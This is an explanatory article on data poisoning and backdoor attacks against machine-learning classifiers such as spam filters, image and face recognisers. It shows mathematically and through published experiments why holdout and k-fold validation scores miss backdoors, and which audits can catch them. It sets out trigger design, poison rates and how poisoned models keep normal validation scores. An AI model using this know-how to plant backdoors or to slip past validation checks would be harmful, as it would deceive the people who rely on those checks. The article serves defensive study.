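# Why poisoned training data can pass holdout and k-fold validation, and which audits detect it

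## Poisoned data, validation and audits: the basic ideas

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. A person who can add to or alter a training set, for instance by posting text that a developer later collects, can change how the finished model behaves. The first known attack was in 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers normally judge a model by its score on examples they kept out of training, and a poisoned model can score as well on these as a clean one. Finding the poison then takes an audit, which is a separate check of the data or the model designed for that purpose.

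A spam filter provides a small example of the problem. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) trained a small neural network on about 5,000 public emails, roughly a fifth of them spam. They then added a joke verse to the end of a tenth of the training spam, relabelled those messages as legitimate, and trained the network again. Averaged over five runs, the clean filter classified 97.4% of ordinary mail correctly and the poisoned filter 97.9%. This gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so the poison did not really improve the filter. When spam ended with the verse, the clean filter let 12% of it through, while the poisoned filter let all of it through.

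### Validation and the errors it was built to catch

A training example is an input together with the answer the model should learn to give. That answer is the label. For the filter, the input x is the text of an email and the label y is either "spam" or "legitimate". Training adjusts the model f until its predictions f(x) fit the labels. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad a single prediction is, and the simplest one is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The test error is the average loss on new examples:

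Err = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Here (X, Y) is a new example and E means the average over all examples that might turn up. With the 0-or-1 loss, test error is one minus accuracy. Developers can only estimate test error, because they don't have the future examples.

The loss on the training examples themselves is a poor estimate. A flexible model can partly memorise its training set, quirks included, and then do worse on anything new. This is overfitting. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace the warning to a 1931 paper in psychology by Larson, and holdout validation came out of the same work. It has three steps:

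1. Shuffle the examples and set some aside, say a fifth.
2. Train the model on the rest.
3. Average the model's loss on the examples set aside.

A single split wastes data, and its result depends on which examples happened to land where. In k-fold cross-validation every example serves for both training and testing, though never in the same round:

1. Shuffle the examples and cut them into k equal parts, or folds.
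2. Leave out the first fold, train on the other k − 1, and record the loss on each example in the fold left out. The prediction for each of those examples is its out-of-fold prediction.
3. Repeat with every other fold left out in turn.
4. Average all the recorded losses.

With 5,000 emails and k = 10, each of ten models trains on 4,500 emails and predicts the other 500. The developer usually then trains a final model on all 5,000 and discards the ten. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one email at a time, would require training 5,000 models. *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* reports early results suggesting that ten-fold cross-validation may be better than leave-one-out at picking a good classifier, which is partly why ten folds became common.

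Both procedures expose overfitting, since memorised answers are little help on unseen examples. Both also assume, in Arlot and Celisse's terms, that the data are identically distributed and that the training and validation samples are independent. This means the test examples have to resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. An attacker can break this assumption by choosing some of the training examples and, in some attacks, the inputs that arrive later.

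Cross-validation has another limit, which applies even to clean data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for linear regression fitted by least squares, the procedure estimates the average error of models fitted to many training sets of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand. That average may be enough for a researcher comparing training methods, but an auditor wants to know about the model going into service, which k-fold cross-validation never tests.

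### Three aims of poisoning

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to lower accuracy in general, and are called availability or indiscriminate poisoning. An early attack on spam filters put long runs of words from legitimate mail into training messages labeled as spam, so the filter began to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues write that standard performance metrics usually reveal such attacks because the loss of accuracy is large, so ordinary validation copes with them fairly well. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, makes the same point from the attacker's side, since a buyer who tests a model before accepting it would reject one whose accuracy had collapsed.

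Targeted poisoning changes a model's predictions on one or a few chosen inputs. The attacker alters only the training data and leaves those inputs unchanged when the model is in use. The validation set may well not include them. Even if it includes one, a single extra mistake among the roughly 760 test emails in the spam experiment would lower accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

The spam filter with the verse is an example of the third aim, planting a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker has to influence both the training data and the later input, but one trigger works on any number of messages. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise it would disturb the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Because the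 trigger is rare, an ordinary test set doesn't contain it.

A backdoor can also make a filter block messages it should let through. In *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message filters, poisoned training data taught a filter to flag harmless messages that contained a chosen word. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack worked on up to 54% of such messages and lowered overall accuracy by 1.58%. An owner might notice a drop of that size by comparing the filter with a clean one, but otherwise the lower score would look like normal performance.

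The poison rate, written ε, is the fraction of training examples that the attacker has added or altered. Published rates aren't always directly comparable because their denominators vary. For example, Roychoudhury and Veldanda poisoned 10% of the training spam, which was about 73 messages, or about 2% of the whole training set.

### When the labels are correct

Anyone who had read those 73 messages would have seen obvious spam labeled "legitimate". In clean-label poisoning, however, every altered example has a label that looks correct to a person, and the harm comes from the content of the input. Attackers may have to use this method because they can't choose the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods assign the label.

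Because of this restriction, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, describes them as stealthier but less often successful than attacks that change labels. They also evade the most natural form of data cleaning, having people re-check the labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that simple label checks are not enough, and that defences have to look for anomalies in the model's internal representation of the examples or in how training proceeds.

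### Two scores and two kinds of validation data

Experiments on backdoors therefore report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Measuring attack success rate requires a separate test set. For its image experiments, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses one unmodified test set and another made by stamping the trigger, a small white square, onto test images from outside the attacker's target class.

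The definition in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) also counts only examples whose true label differs from the one the attacker wants. Without this restriction, if Roychoudhury and Veldanda had added the verse to every test email and counted how many the filter passed, even their clean filter would have shown an "attack success rate" of about 81%, because most of the mail was legitimate. The clean filter's rate should also be reported alongside the poisoned filter's. It was 12% with the verse and 25% with a second trigger, a quotation attributed to Pascal, so a little of the poisoned filter's measured success came from the added text alone.

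Language models often have no fixed set of classes, so the measure is defined more loosely for them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines it as the number of malicious results divided by the number of requests that contain the trigger.

An owner who does not know the trigger cannot build the second test set and must rely on whatever validation data are available. These data come in two kinds, and much of what follows depends on which kind the owner has.

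A random holdout set from the suspect pool contains poison at about the same rate as the training data. If 2% of the pool is spam that contains the verse and is labeled "legitimate", about 20 of 1,000 held-out messages will be poisoned. A filter that has learned the backdoor lets these messages through, which counts as correct because it matches their labels. A filter that has not learned it blocks most of them, and each block counts as an error. Using more folds does not help, because every fold comes from the same pool.

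A trusted set is a small collection of examples whose origin someone has checked and which the developer assumes are free of poison. Its labels are sound, so it gives a reliable measure of clean accuracy, but a good result on it doesn't rule out a backdoor. In the spam experiment, the poisoned filter did well on the clean validation emails because none of them ended with the verse. A trusted set also gives an audit a sample of what uncorrupted data look like. *SAGE* (2026), for example, starts from verified examples to clean a poisoned training set. Building a trusted set takes a lot of work, because checking the labels isn't enough to catch clean-label poisoning and someone has to establish where each example came from.

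### What an auditor can examine

Cinà and colleagues classify defences by what the defender can access: the training data, a separate clean validation set, control over training, and the model's parameters. A defender can have a clean validation set alongside any other kind of access, so it makes sense to treat it separately. It also makes sense to add the case of an auditor who can only query the model.

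- **The training data.** The auditor can read and search the examples, compare them with one another and remove some. A company that trains its own filter is in this position. One that downloads a finished filter is not.
- **The training run.** The auditor can retrain the model with some examples left out, or watch how quickly it fits each one. Out-of-fold predictions need this kind of access, and for a large model it is expensive.
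- **The weights.** These are the numbers that training has set. With them the auditor can run the model on any input and record its latent features, the numbers it computes in its inner layers. The auditor can also attempt trigger reconstruction, a search for an input pattern that activates a backdoor.
- **Only the outputs.** The auditor sends inputs and reads the answers, sometimes with a confidence attached. Customers of a model that runs on someone else's servers seldom get more.

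Roychoudhury and Veldanda describe a small business that downloads a ready-made filter along with a small clean validation set. The business has the filter's weights and some clean mail but not the training data, so it can't search that data for the verse.

### Measuring how well an audit works

Most detectors give each example a suspicion score and flag those that score above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Audits of finished models use the same definitions, with models in place of examples.

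Suppose a detector scores nine examples. The four poisoned ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five clean ones get 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags three of the four poisoned examples and one of the five clean ones, so its true-positive rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags all four poisoned examples but raises the false-positive rate to 60%.

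The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves through every possible value. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting a tie as half. In the example there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one poisoned and one clean example, and the poisoned one scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

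The AUC doesn't account for how rare the poison is, though rarity affects what share of the flagged examples are poisoned. In a dataset of 100,000 examples with 1% poisoned, a detector using the 0.55 threshold, with the same 75% true-positive rate and 20% false-positive rate, finds 750 of the 1,000 poisoned examples but also flags 19,800 clean ones. Fewer than 4% of the flagged examples are poisoned. If the false-positive rate were 1% instead, the detector would flag only 990 clean examples, and 43% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

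## What validation measures when the data are poisoned: the mathematics

When part of a pool is poisoned, a random holdout set from it measures a blend of two errors. Statisticians describe such a pool with Huber's contamination model, which Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, write as

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the distribution of clean examples, Q is the distribution of corrupted ones, and ε is the expected share of corrupted examples, which for a poisoned pool is the poison rate. Q can be any distribution, so the corrupted examples can be randomly mislabeled or carefully designed by an attacker. Corruption is common even without an attacker. Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning*, cite a range of 1–10% for routine datasets.

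### The average that cross-validation estimates

Write R_P(f) for the expected loss of a model f on a new clean example, and R_Q(f) for its expected loss on a new poisoned one. Suppose the owner trains f on part of the pool and tests it on a held-out example. With probability 1 − ε that example is clean, and with probability ε it is poisoned. The expected held-out loss is therefore

R_pool(f) = (1 − ε) R_P(f) + ε R_Q(f)

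Subtracting the clean error from both sides gives

R_pool(f) − R_P(f) = ε [ R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ]

With the 0-or-1 loss, both errors in the bracket lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between −1 and 1. The model's pool error therefore differs from its clean error by at most ε, which is one percentage point at a poison rate of 1%. Both of these errors belong to the poisoned model, so the bound doesn't compare it with a model trained on clean data. If poisoning has made the model worse on clean data, R_P(f) already includes that damage.

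In k-fold cross-validation, the formula holds for each of the k models. Bates and colleagues describe an average over similar training sets, which here are sets with the same share of poison.

An attacker who reads the clean data before writing the poison breaks the assumption that all examples are independent draws. But the formula still holds as arithmetic for any given pool. The cross-validated error equals the clean share times the error rate on the clean examples, plus the poisoned share times the error rate on the poisoned ones.

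### Why neither score limits the damage on triggered inputs

Let T be the distribution of inputs that carry the trigger, with their true labels. For a spam filter, R_T(f) is the share of triggered spam that gets through, which is the attack success rate. If inputs from T make up a share p of clean data, they contribute p × R_T(f) to the clean error. The other inputs can't contribute less than zero, so

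R_T(f) ≤ R_P(f) / p

This limit is informative only when p is larger than the clean error. For a filter with a clean error of 5%, the trigger would have to appear in more than 5% of ordinary inputs. When p is zero, there is no limit. Two filters can then agree on every email that P could produce, and so have the same clean error, while one blocks all triggered spam and the other passes all of it.

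The pool does contain triggered emails, but a filter matches their labels only when the backdoor works. If A is the attack success rate, the error on the poisoned examples is 1 − A, and

R_pool(f) = (1 − ε) R_P(f) + ε (1 − A)

For a given clean error, the score improves by at most ε as the attack success rate A rises. With clean-label poisoning, a model tends to get the poisoned examples right whether or not it has learned the backdoor, so the score hardly depends on A.

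### An example with 10,000 emails

Suppose a pool of 10,000 emails includes 100 spam messages that contain a trigger and are labelled "legitimate". The owner runs five-fold cross-validation, and the models misclassify 5% of clean mail. For simplicity, assume that the backdoor works either every time or never, and that a filter without the backdoor recognises all the triggered spam.

| | Backdoor learned | Backdoor not learned |
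|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 9,900 clean emails | 495 | 495 |
| Mistakes on 100 poisoned emails | 0 | 100 |
| Cross-validated error | 4.95% | 5.95% |
| Triggered spam let through in use | 100% | 0% |

The successful attack gives the better score, an error rate of 4.95% compared with 5.95% for the failed attack. The usual standard error for such a score is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, so the owner can't distinguish 4.95% from the 5% expected from clean data. The failed attack's score is more than four standard errors above 5%. An owner who knew what score to expect would therefore accept the pool with the effective poison and investigate the one where the poison had no effect.

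The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than 0.22 points. The usual formula treats the recorded losses as independent, but they are correlated because the models share training data. Bates and colleagues show that ignoring this correlation makes the standard error too small. In their simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the target. Ten thousand emails are a much easier case, but any correction makes the two scores harder to tell apart.

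Assuming that a filter without the backdoor catches all the triggered spam is also slightly optimistic. Roychoudhury and Veldanda's clean filter let through 12% of the spam that ended with the verse. At that rate, the failed attack would cause 88 extra mistakes and a score of 5.83%, still well above the successful attack's score.

### More folds and repeated splits

Reshuffling the pool or cutting it into more folds does not change how much the poison counts. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, give each example two weights, one for its share of the testing and one for its share of the training. In k-fold cross-validation, both weights equal 1/n for each of the n examples, for any k and any number of repetitions. So the 100 poisoned emails make up 1% of the testing and 1% of the training whether the owner runs five folds once or ten folds a hundred times.

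O'Connell and Speiser also prove that the variance of a cross-validation score has two parts: sampling variance, which comes from which examples are in the pool, and split noise, which comes from how they are randomly assigned to folds. Repeating cross-validation with new splits reduces only the split noise, and to a first approximation the variance of k-fold cross-validation does not depend on k. Their theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one population, which for a poisoned pool is the mixture of P and Q. Repetition therefore gives a steadier estimate of R_pool but does not remove the poison's effect on it.

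With more folds, each model trains on a larger part of the pool, which brings it closer to the deployed model but also exposes it to more of the poison. Each model trains on an average of 80 poisoned emails with five folds and 90 with ten. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a model tested on a poisoned email trains on the other 99. For one of the five models in the example to train on no poison, the shuffle would have to put all 100 poisoned emails in the same fold. If all the poison came from one source, the owner could do this by splitting the folds by source instead of at random. The model tested on that source would then not have trained on the trigger, and its errors there would stand out.

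### Single targets and wholly altered pools

A single targeted input barely affects an average. If a test set of 10,000 examples happened to include it, a mistake on it would raise the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, about a twentieth of the standard error in the email example. A trusted set has the same weakness because its score is also an average.

At the other extreme, an attacker may supply or alter nearly the whole pool. The bound of ε is then almost uninformative, because ε is close to 1. Suppose 95% of a pool is altered, and a model trained on it gets wrong 2% of the altered examples and 90% of the clean ones. Its pool error is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.4%. A random holdout set would show an error of about 6.4%, while even a small trusted set would show that the model fails on most clean examples.

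### Choosing settings on contaminated folds

Owners also use cross-validation to choose a model's settings, keeping whichever has the lowest score. On a poisoned pool, this minimises R_pool instead of R_P. Suppose that in the email example one setting learns the backdoor and scores 4.95%, while another does not learn it. The second setting's score is 0.99 times its clean error plus one percentage point, so it is chosen only if its clean error is below about 4.0%. The owner could therefore reject a filter that has no backdoor and whose error on ordinary mail is nearly one percentage point lower than the backdoored filter's.

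Statisticians have long known a version of this problem, mostly with accidental outliers and in regression, where a model predicts a number. Arlot and Celisse cite Härdle (1984) as showing that cross-validation with an ordinary loss function fails when outliers are present. In *Cross-validation in nonparametric regression with outliers*, Leung (2005) measured how badly it fails at choosing a bandwidth, which sets how widely a curve-smoothing method averages over neighbouring points. Leung generated 100 datasets, each with 257 noisy points around a sine wave, and for each one compared the bandwidth chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation with the best bandwidth.

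With ordinary noise, validation chose a bandwidth within 20% of the best one in 53 of the 100 datasets. That number fell to 33 when a tenth of the noise came from a much wider distribution, and to 20 when a fifth came from an even wider one. The robust smoother already limited the effect of outliers, so the problem was in the validation step, where squaring the errors let a few extreme ones dominate. Using absolute errors instead raised the counts for the two contaminated cases to 61 and 67.

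Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, describes this weakness with a breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted test examples that can make a wrong model look at least as good as the right one. When the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, a single bad example can be enough, so the breakdown point falls to zero as the test set grows. Cross-validation does not help because it also averages the losses. In one simulation, 5% of the noise came from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values. The average test loss could not distinguish the true regression coefficients from estimated ones, and occasionally ranked the true ones slightly lower. The true coefficients ranked higher once Werner removed the contaminated test examples, but the owner of a poisoned dataset wouldn't know which examples to remove.

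Several remedies limit the influence of a corrupted minority. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) replaces the average loss on each test fold with a median of means, which splits the fold into blocks, averages the losses within each block, and takes the median of those averages. The method needs at least twice as many blocks as there are outliers. Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle (2018) built a full selection procedure on the same principle in *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning*. Another remedy is to drop the test examples with the largest losses. Werner found that such trimming often failed even in simple settings, partly because a fold can, by chance, contain more bad examples than the procedure trims. *Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices* (2023) adds that in a heavily contaminated dataset, bad examples may make up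 more than half of some folds.

These remedies work poorly against a learned backdoor because they treat large losses as the sign of corruption. In backdoor poison the trigger predicts the label, whereas Werner assumes that outliers generally follow no model linking the input to the answer. Once a filter has learned the link between trigger and label, its losses on the poisoned emails are close to zero, so trimming would throw out difficult clean emails and keep the poison.

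Wrong validation labels don't always spoil the choice of model. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied labels that are wrong at random, with a probability that depends only on the true class. They proved that if the correct label is still the most common one in every class, and a perfect classifier is available, then that classifier also has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels. Suppose annotators flip a quarter of the labels in each of two classes. A classifier with clean accuracy a then scores

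0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

A perfect classifier scores only 75% on the noisy labels, but the noise doesn't change which of two classifiers scores higher. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) makes a related argument for stopping training when accuracy on noisy held-out labels starts to fall. The proof that the order is preserved assumes that mislabeling depends only on the class. A backdoor violates this assumption because the poisoned emails have wrong labels when they contain the trigger, so the mislabeling also depends on the input.

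### Excess capacity and backdoors

The mixture formula allows a model to combine a low clean error with a high attack success rate, but it leaves open which models can do so. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, answer this question for a simplified setting with the following assumptions:

- There are two classes, and each makes up at least 2% of the data.
- A true classifier h* labels every example correctly, and it belongs to H, the set of classifiers from which the learner can choose.
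- The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing a member of H with the fewest errors on the training set.
- The attacker takes random examples of one class, adds a trigger that does not change their true label, labels them as the other class and puts them in the training set.

The main quantity is memorization capacity. It is the largest number k for which there are separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination without making errors on clean data. That is, for every way of assigning one of the two labels to each set, some classifier in H gives each set its assigned label and also agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1, so its clean error is exactly zero. Memorization capacity counts the irrelevant rules that a model can learn without losing clean accuracy. It can't exceed the VC dimension, a standard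 measure of flexibility, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination.

Manoj and Blum prove that if this capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the available triggers can produce, then a successful backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is on the order of

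m ≈ (VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / a

where a is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the accepted chance that the attack as a whole fails. The size of the clean training set does not appear. An owner can keep adding clean data without stopping the attack, and as the poison rate ε falls toward zero, so does the most that the poisoned examples can change the validation score.

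A linear spam filter, which gives each word a weight and sums the weights, has this kind of spare capacity. Suppose its vocabulary has 20,000 words but real mail contains only 19,000 of them. The filter can give the other 1,000 words any weights without changing its decisions about real mail. Manoj and Blum show that linear classifiers in d dimensions have a memorization capacity of at least d − s when the clean data occupy only s of those dimensions, so the capacity here is at least 1,000.

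Capacity is zero when the clean data spread over an entire convex region and the classifier is a straight boundary through the origin. Any shift of the boundary then changes the answer for inputs that really occur, so a backdoor would lower clean accuracy. For more flexible classifiers, full coverage doesn't guarantee zero capacity. If the data cover the interval from 0 to 1, a classifier that can switch labels at least two more times than the task requires can flip its answer at a single point without lowering clean accuracy, because that point has probability zero.

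The theorem does not apply directly to a working neural network, because few real tasks have a perfect classifier and training a large network only approximates empirical risk minimisation. The choice of learner also matters. Manoj and Blum prove that if a linear classifier must separate the classes by a wide margin using bounded weights, and the trigger changes each input by no more than the margin, then no permitted classifier can fit both the clean examples and enough poisoned ones. The training loss therefore stays above zero, which makes the attack detectable.

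### What a good score does establish

Suppose a model fails on a share q of some kind of input, and the owner tests n such inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For a perfect score on 3,000 emails, this upper bound is about 0.1%.

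That figure applies only to the distribution from which the owner drew the tests. Three thousand emails without the trigger don't test how the filter handles triggered spam. If the trigger occurred in one ordinary email out of 100,000, the owner would need about 300,000 emails for a 95% chance of including one. Its past frequency wouldn't indicate its future frequency, since the attacker decides when to use it. If the owner somehow learned the trigger, testing 300 triggered spam messages without a failure would put the attack success rate below 1%, but only for that trigger.

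A trusted set catches poisoning that lowers clean accuracy if the owner knows what accuracy to expect, for instance from an earlier model trained on checked data. With 1,000 trusted emails and an expected error of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. A rise to 8% would stand out, but a rise to 6% could be chance.

The owner can also compare the trusted score with the pool score. For one model, the expected difference (pool minus trusted) is ε [ R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ]. In the email example, the pool error is 0.95 points higher than the trusted error when the attack fails and 0.05 points lower when it succeeds. To measure the trusted error precisely enough to detect a 0.05-point difference, the owner would need about 760,000 trusted emails, and even then the pool score's standard error of 0.22 points would be too large for the owner to detect the difference.

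A trusted set can also improve the choice of settings. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) studied regularisation, a penalty on complexity, in logistic regression and neural networks trained on images. The simulated attacker knew everything about the system and aimed to raise its overall error. A penalty fixed in advance reduced clean accuracy if it was too strong and left the model fragile if it was too weak. When the defender instead tuned the penalty on a small trusted set, it grew stronger as the number of poisoned examples rose and reduced the damage. This worked because the attack raised the error on clean examples, which the defender was minimising. Such tuning cannot distinguish a filter that resists a backdoor from one that has learned it if both make the same mistakes on trusted mail.

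## Experiments on classifiers: validation scores beside attack success

Researchers have measured the gap between validation scores and damage mostly on image classifiers, by training the same kind of network with and without poisoned data. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards. They are still useful because they compare the validation scores of clean and poisoned networks and also measure the harm.

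### Backdoors in digits, road signs and faces

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user accepts the network if it is accurate enough on validation data that the trainer has never seen, so in effect the user has a trusted set.

Gu and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small network trained on clean data misclassified 0.50% of the test images. They then poisoned the training set so that a network would classify any digit with a small mark in the corner as the next digit up. The poisoned network misclassified 0.48% of the unmarked images and classified 99.4% of the marked ones as the attacker intended.

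The experiments also covered all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and sometimes slightly below it, while the attack failed on at most 0.09% of marked images. The attack still worked when poison made up only 10% of the training set. Larger shares raised the error on clean images.

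In a harder test using 8,612 photographs of US road signs in three classes, a detector trained on clean data averaged 90.0% accuracy. Three poisoned detectors, each with a different sticker as its trigger, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on signs without stickers. They classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues call the poisoned detectors' averages comparable to the clean detector's, though this description fits the 87.1% detector less well than the other two. That detector recognised only 76.3% of speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean one. A user with a clean detector for comparison and a score for each class could have seen that something was wrong.

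In another version, the sticker caused the detector to output any wrong class. Accuracy on signs with the sticker was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for a detector with no backdoor on the same signs. That second detector scored 90.0% without the sticker, so covering part of the sign accounts for about eight points of the drop in accuracy and the backdoor for the rest.

This backdoor also survived retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of the poisoned US network on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a user might do with a downloaded model. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, higher than the 72.7% scored by an unpoisoned network retrained the same way. When the signs carried the sticker, accuracy fell to 61.6% for the poisoned network and 70.2% for the unpoisoned one. The validation score was misleading even though the user had clean data for both retraining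 and validation.

Gu and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier attack on collaborative learning, in which many users contribute data to a shared model. Poisoning 10% of that data made the model misclassify examples of one class 99% of the time. Ordinary validation would reveal such an attack, because any reasonable test set includes examples of that class.

A backdoor can work with far less than 10% poison. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues trained DeepID, a face-recognition network, on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They held out 12,830 clean images for testing, ten of each person, and counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 85%. The network trained without poison scored 97.83%.

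In one attack, Chen and colleagues added five images of one person, the attacker, to the training data and labelled them as somebody else. Over ten repetitions, the poisoned networks scored between 97.50% and 97.85% on the clean test images, and they classified every test image of the attacker as the other person. The largest drop from the unpoisoned network's score was 0.33 percentage points, or about 42 test images. The paper gives only one score for the unpoisoned network, so it isn't clear how much of this drop would have come from retraining alone.

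Another attack used a faint pattern that would work on any face. With 115 poisoned images, test accuracy was 97.82% and attack success 97.43%. Accuracy fell noticeably only in some runs with many more poisoned images, and the lowest score was 95.59%, with 1,154.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five people wearing real glasses as the trigger. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work on every photograph of two people, but for the other three it still failed on some photographs after 200. Test accuracy stayed the same throughout, so it did not show how well the attack was working.

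At these poison rates, by the mixture formula, a model would score almost the same on a split of the poisoned pool as on clean images. Five poisoned images in 600,000, for example, is a rate of about 0.0008%.

### One misclassified bird

In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues studied targeted, clean-label poisoning on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. In the main example, the attacker wants the network to classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. The poisoned images are slightly altered photographs of dogs, correctly labelled as dogs, and the bird photograph is unaltered.

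To see whether validation would reveal the attack, the researchers trained 72 networks without poison, 72 with a poison rate of 0.5% and 72 with 5%, each from a different random start. Validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% in all three groups. The groups' curves for both validation and training accuracy were indistinguishable throughout training.

The results for the bird were very different. The unpoisoned networks classified it correctly, the networks with 5% poison nearly always classified it as a dog, and those with 0.5% gave mixed results. An owner could notice this only by knowing which photograph to check. The targets came from CIFAR-10's own test set of 10,000 images, where one more mistake lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

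Huang and colleagues then varied the network, the pair of classes and the target, training 60 networks for each setting. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of runs, and the ResNet20 network classified the target bird as a dog in 72% of runs. Overall accuracy dropped noticeably only at a poison rate of 10%.

They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose customers cannot see the training method. When 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, more than 15% of attacks succeeded, with little effect on validation accuracy.

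The same method had much less effect when they aimed it at overall accuracy, raising the error by only a few percentage points. They attribute this to the many more constraints the poison must meet to change the answers for a whole set of images instead of one.

### When the whole pool is altered

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, altered every image in the training set. They wanted people to be able to publish photographs that companies could not use to train models. They added faint noise that made each image extremely easy to fit, so that a network would learn to link the noise with the label and learn little about the picture.

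Networks trained on these images classified clean ones very poorly. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. On photographs of house numbers it fell from 96.02% to 8.22%, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it fell from 60.42% to 12.20%.

Huang and colleagues tested on clean images, but an owner who has only the altered pool would validate on images held out from it. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) measured accuracy on both kinds of images in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. For five versions of the attack, accuracy was between 99.98% and 100% on held-out images from the altered pool and between 10% and 15% on clean images. The poison rate in the mixture formula is 1 here, so the clean error drops out and the pool score measures only performance on altered images.

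Trusted images contain neither the added noise nor a backdoor trigger. Testing on them therefore exposes the failure of a network trained on unlearnable examples, which relies on the noise and fails without it. The same test misses a backdoor, because a backdoored network also learns the ordinary task and fails when the trigger is present.

A tiny trusted set can reveal a failure this large. On 20 trusted images, a network with 95% accuracy would get about 19 right, while one with 15% accuracy would get about three.

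An owner who knows that good networks of this kind score about 95% on CIFAR-10 might also question a pool score of 100%. Zhu and colleagues built detectors based on how easily models fit such data. They note that the attack works only when all the training data are altered, so an owner with a reliable source of unaltered images can use them both to detect the attack and to counter it.

Clean validation data can also help an owner decide when to stop training. In one comparison, Huang and colleagues added the same random noise to every image in a class. The network still learned something useful at first, and its accuracy on clean images collapsed only after about 15 passes through the data. An owner watching clean accuracy could have stopped before the collapse. Accuracy on images held out from the altered pool would probably not have shown the drop, since those images would contain the same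 noise.

### Normal accuracy in a fragile model

In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier attacks on overall accuracy often leave a network doing much better on its training images than on validation images, which can alert the owner. Zhu and colleagues' results show that this warning depends on having clean validation data. He and colleagues designed their attack to avoid the warning even when the validation data is clean. It slightly alters the training images so that the network classifies clean images normally, but small disturbances easily cause it to make errors.

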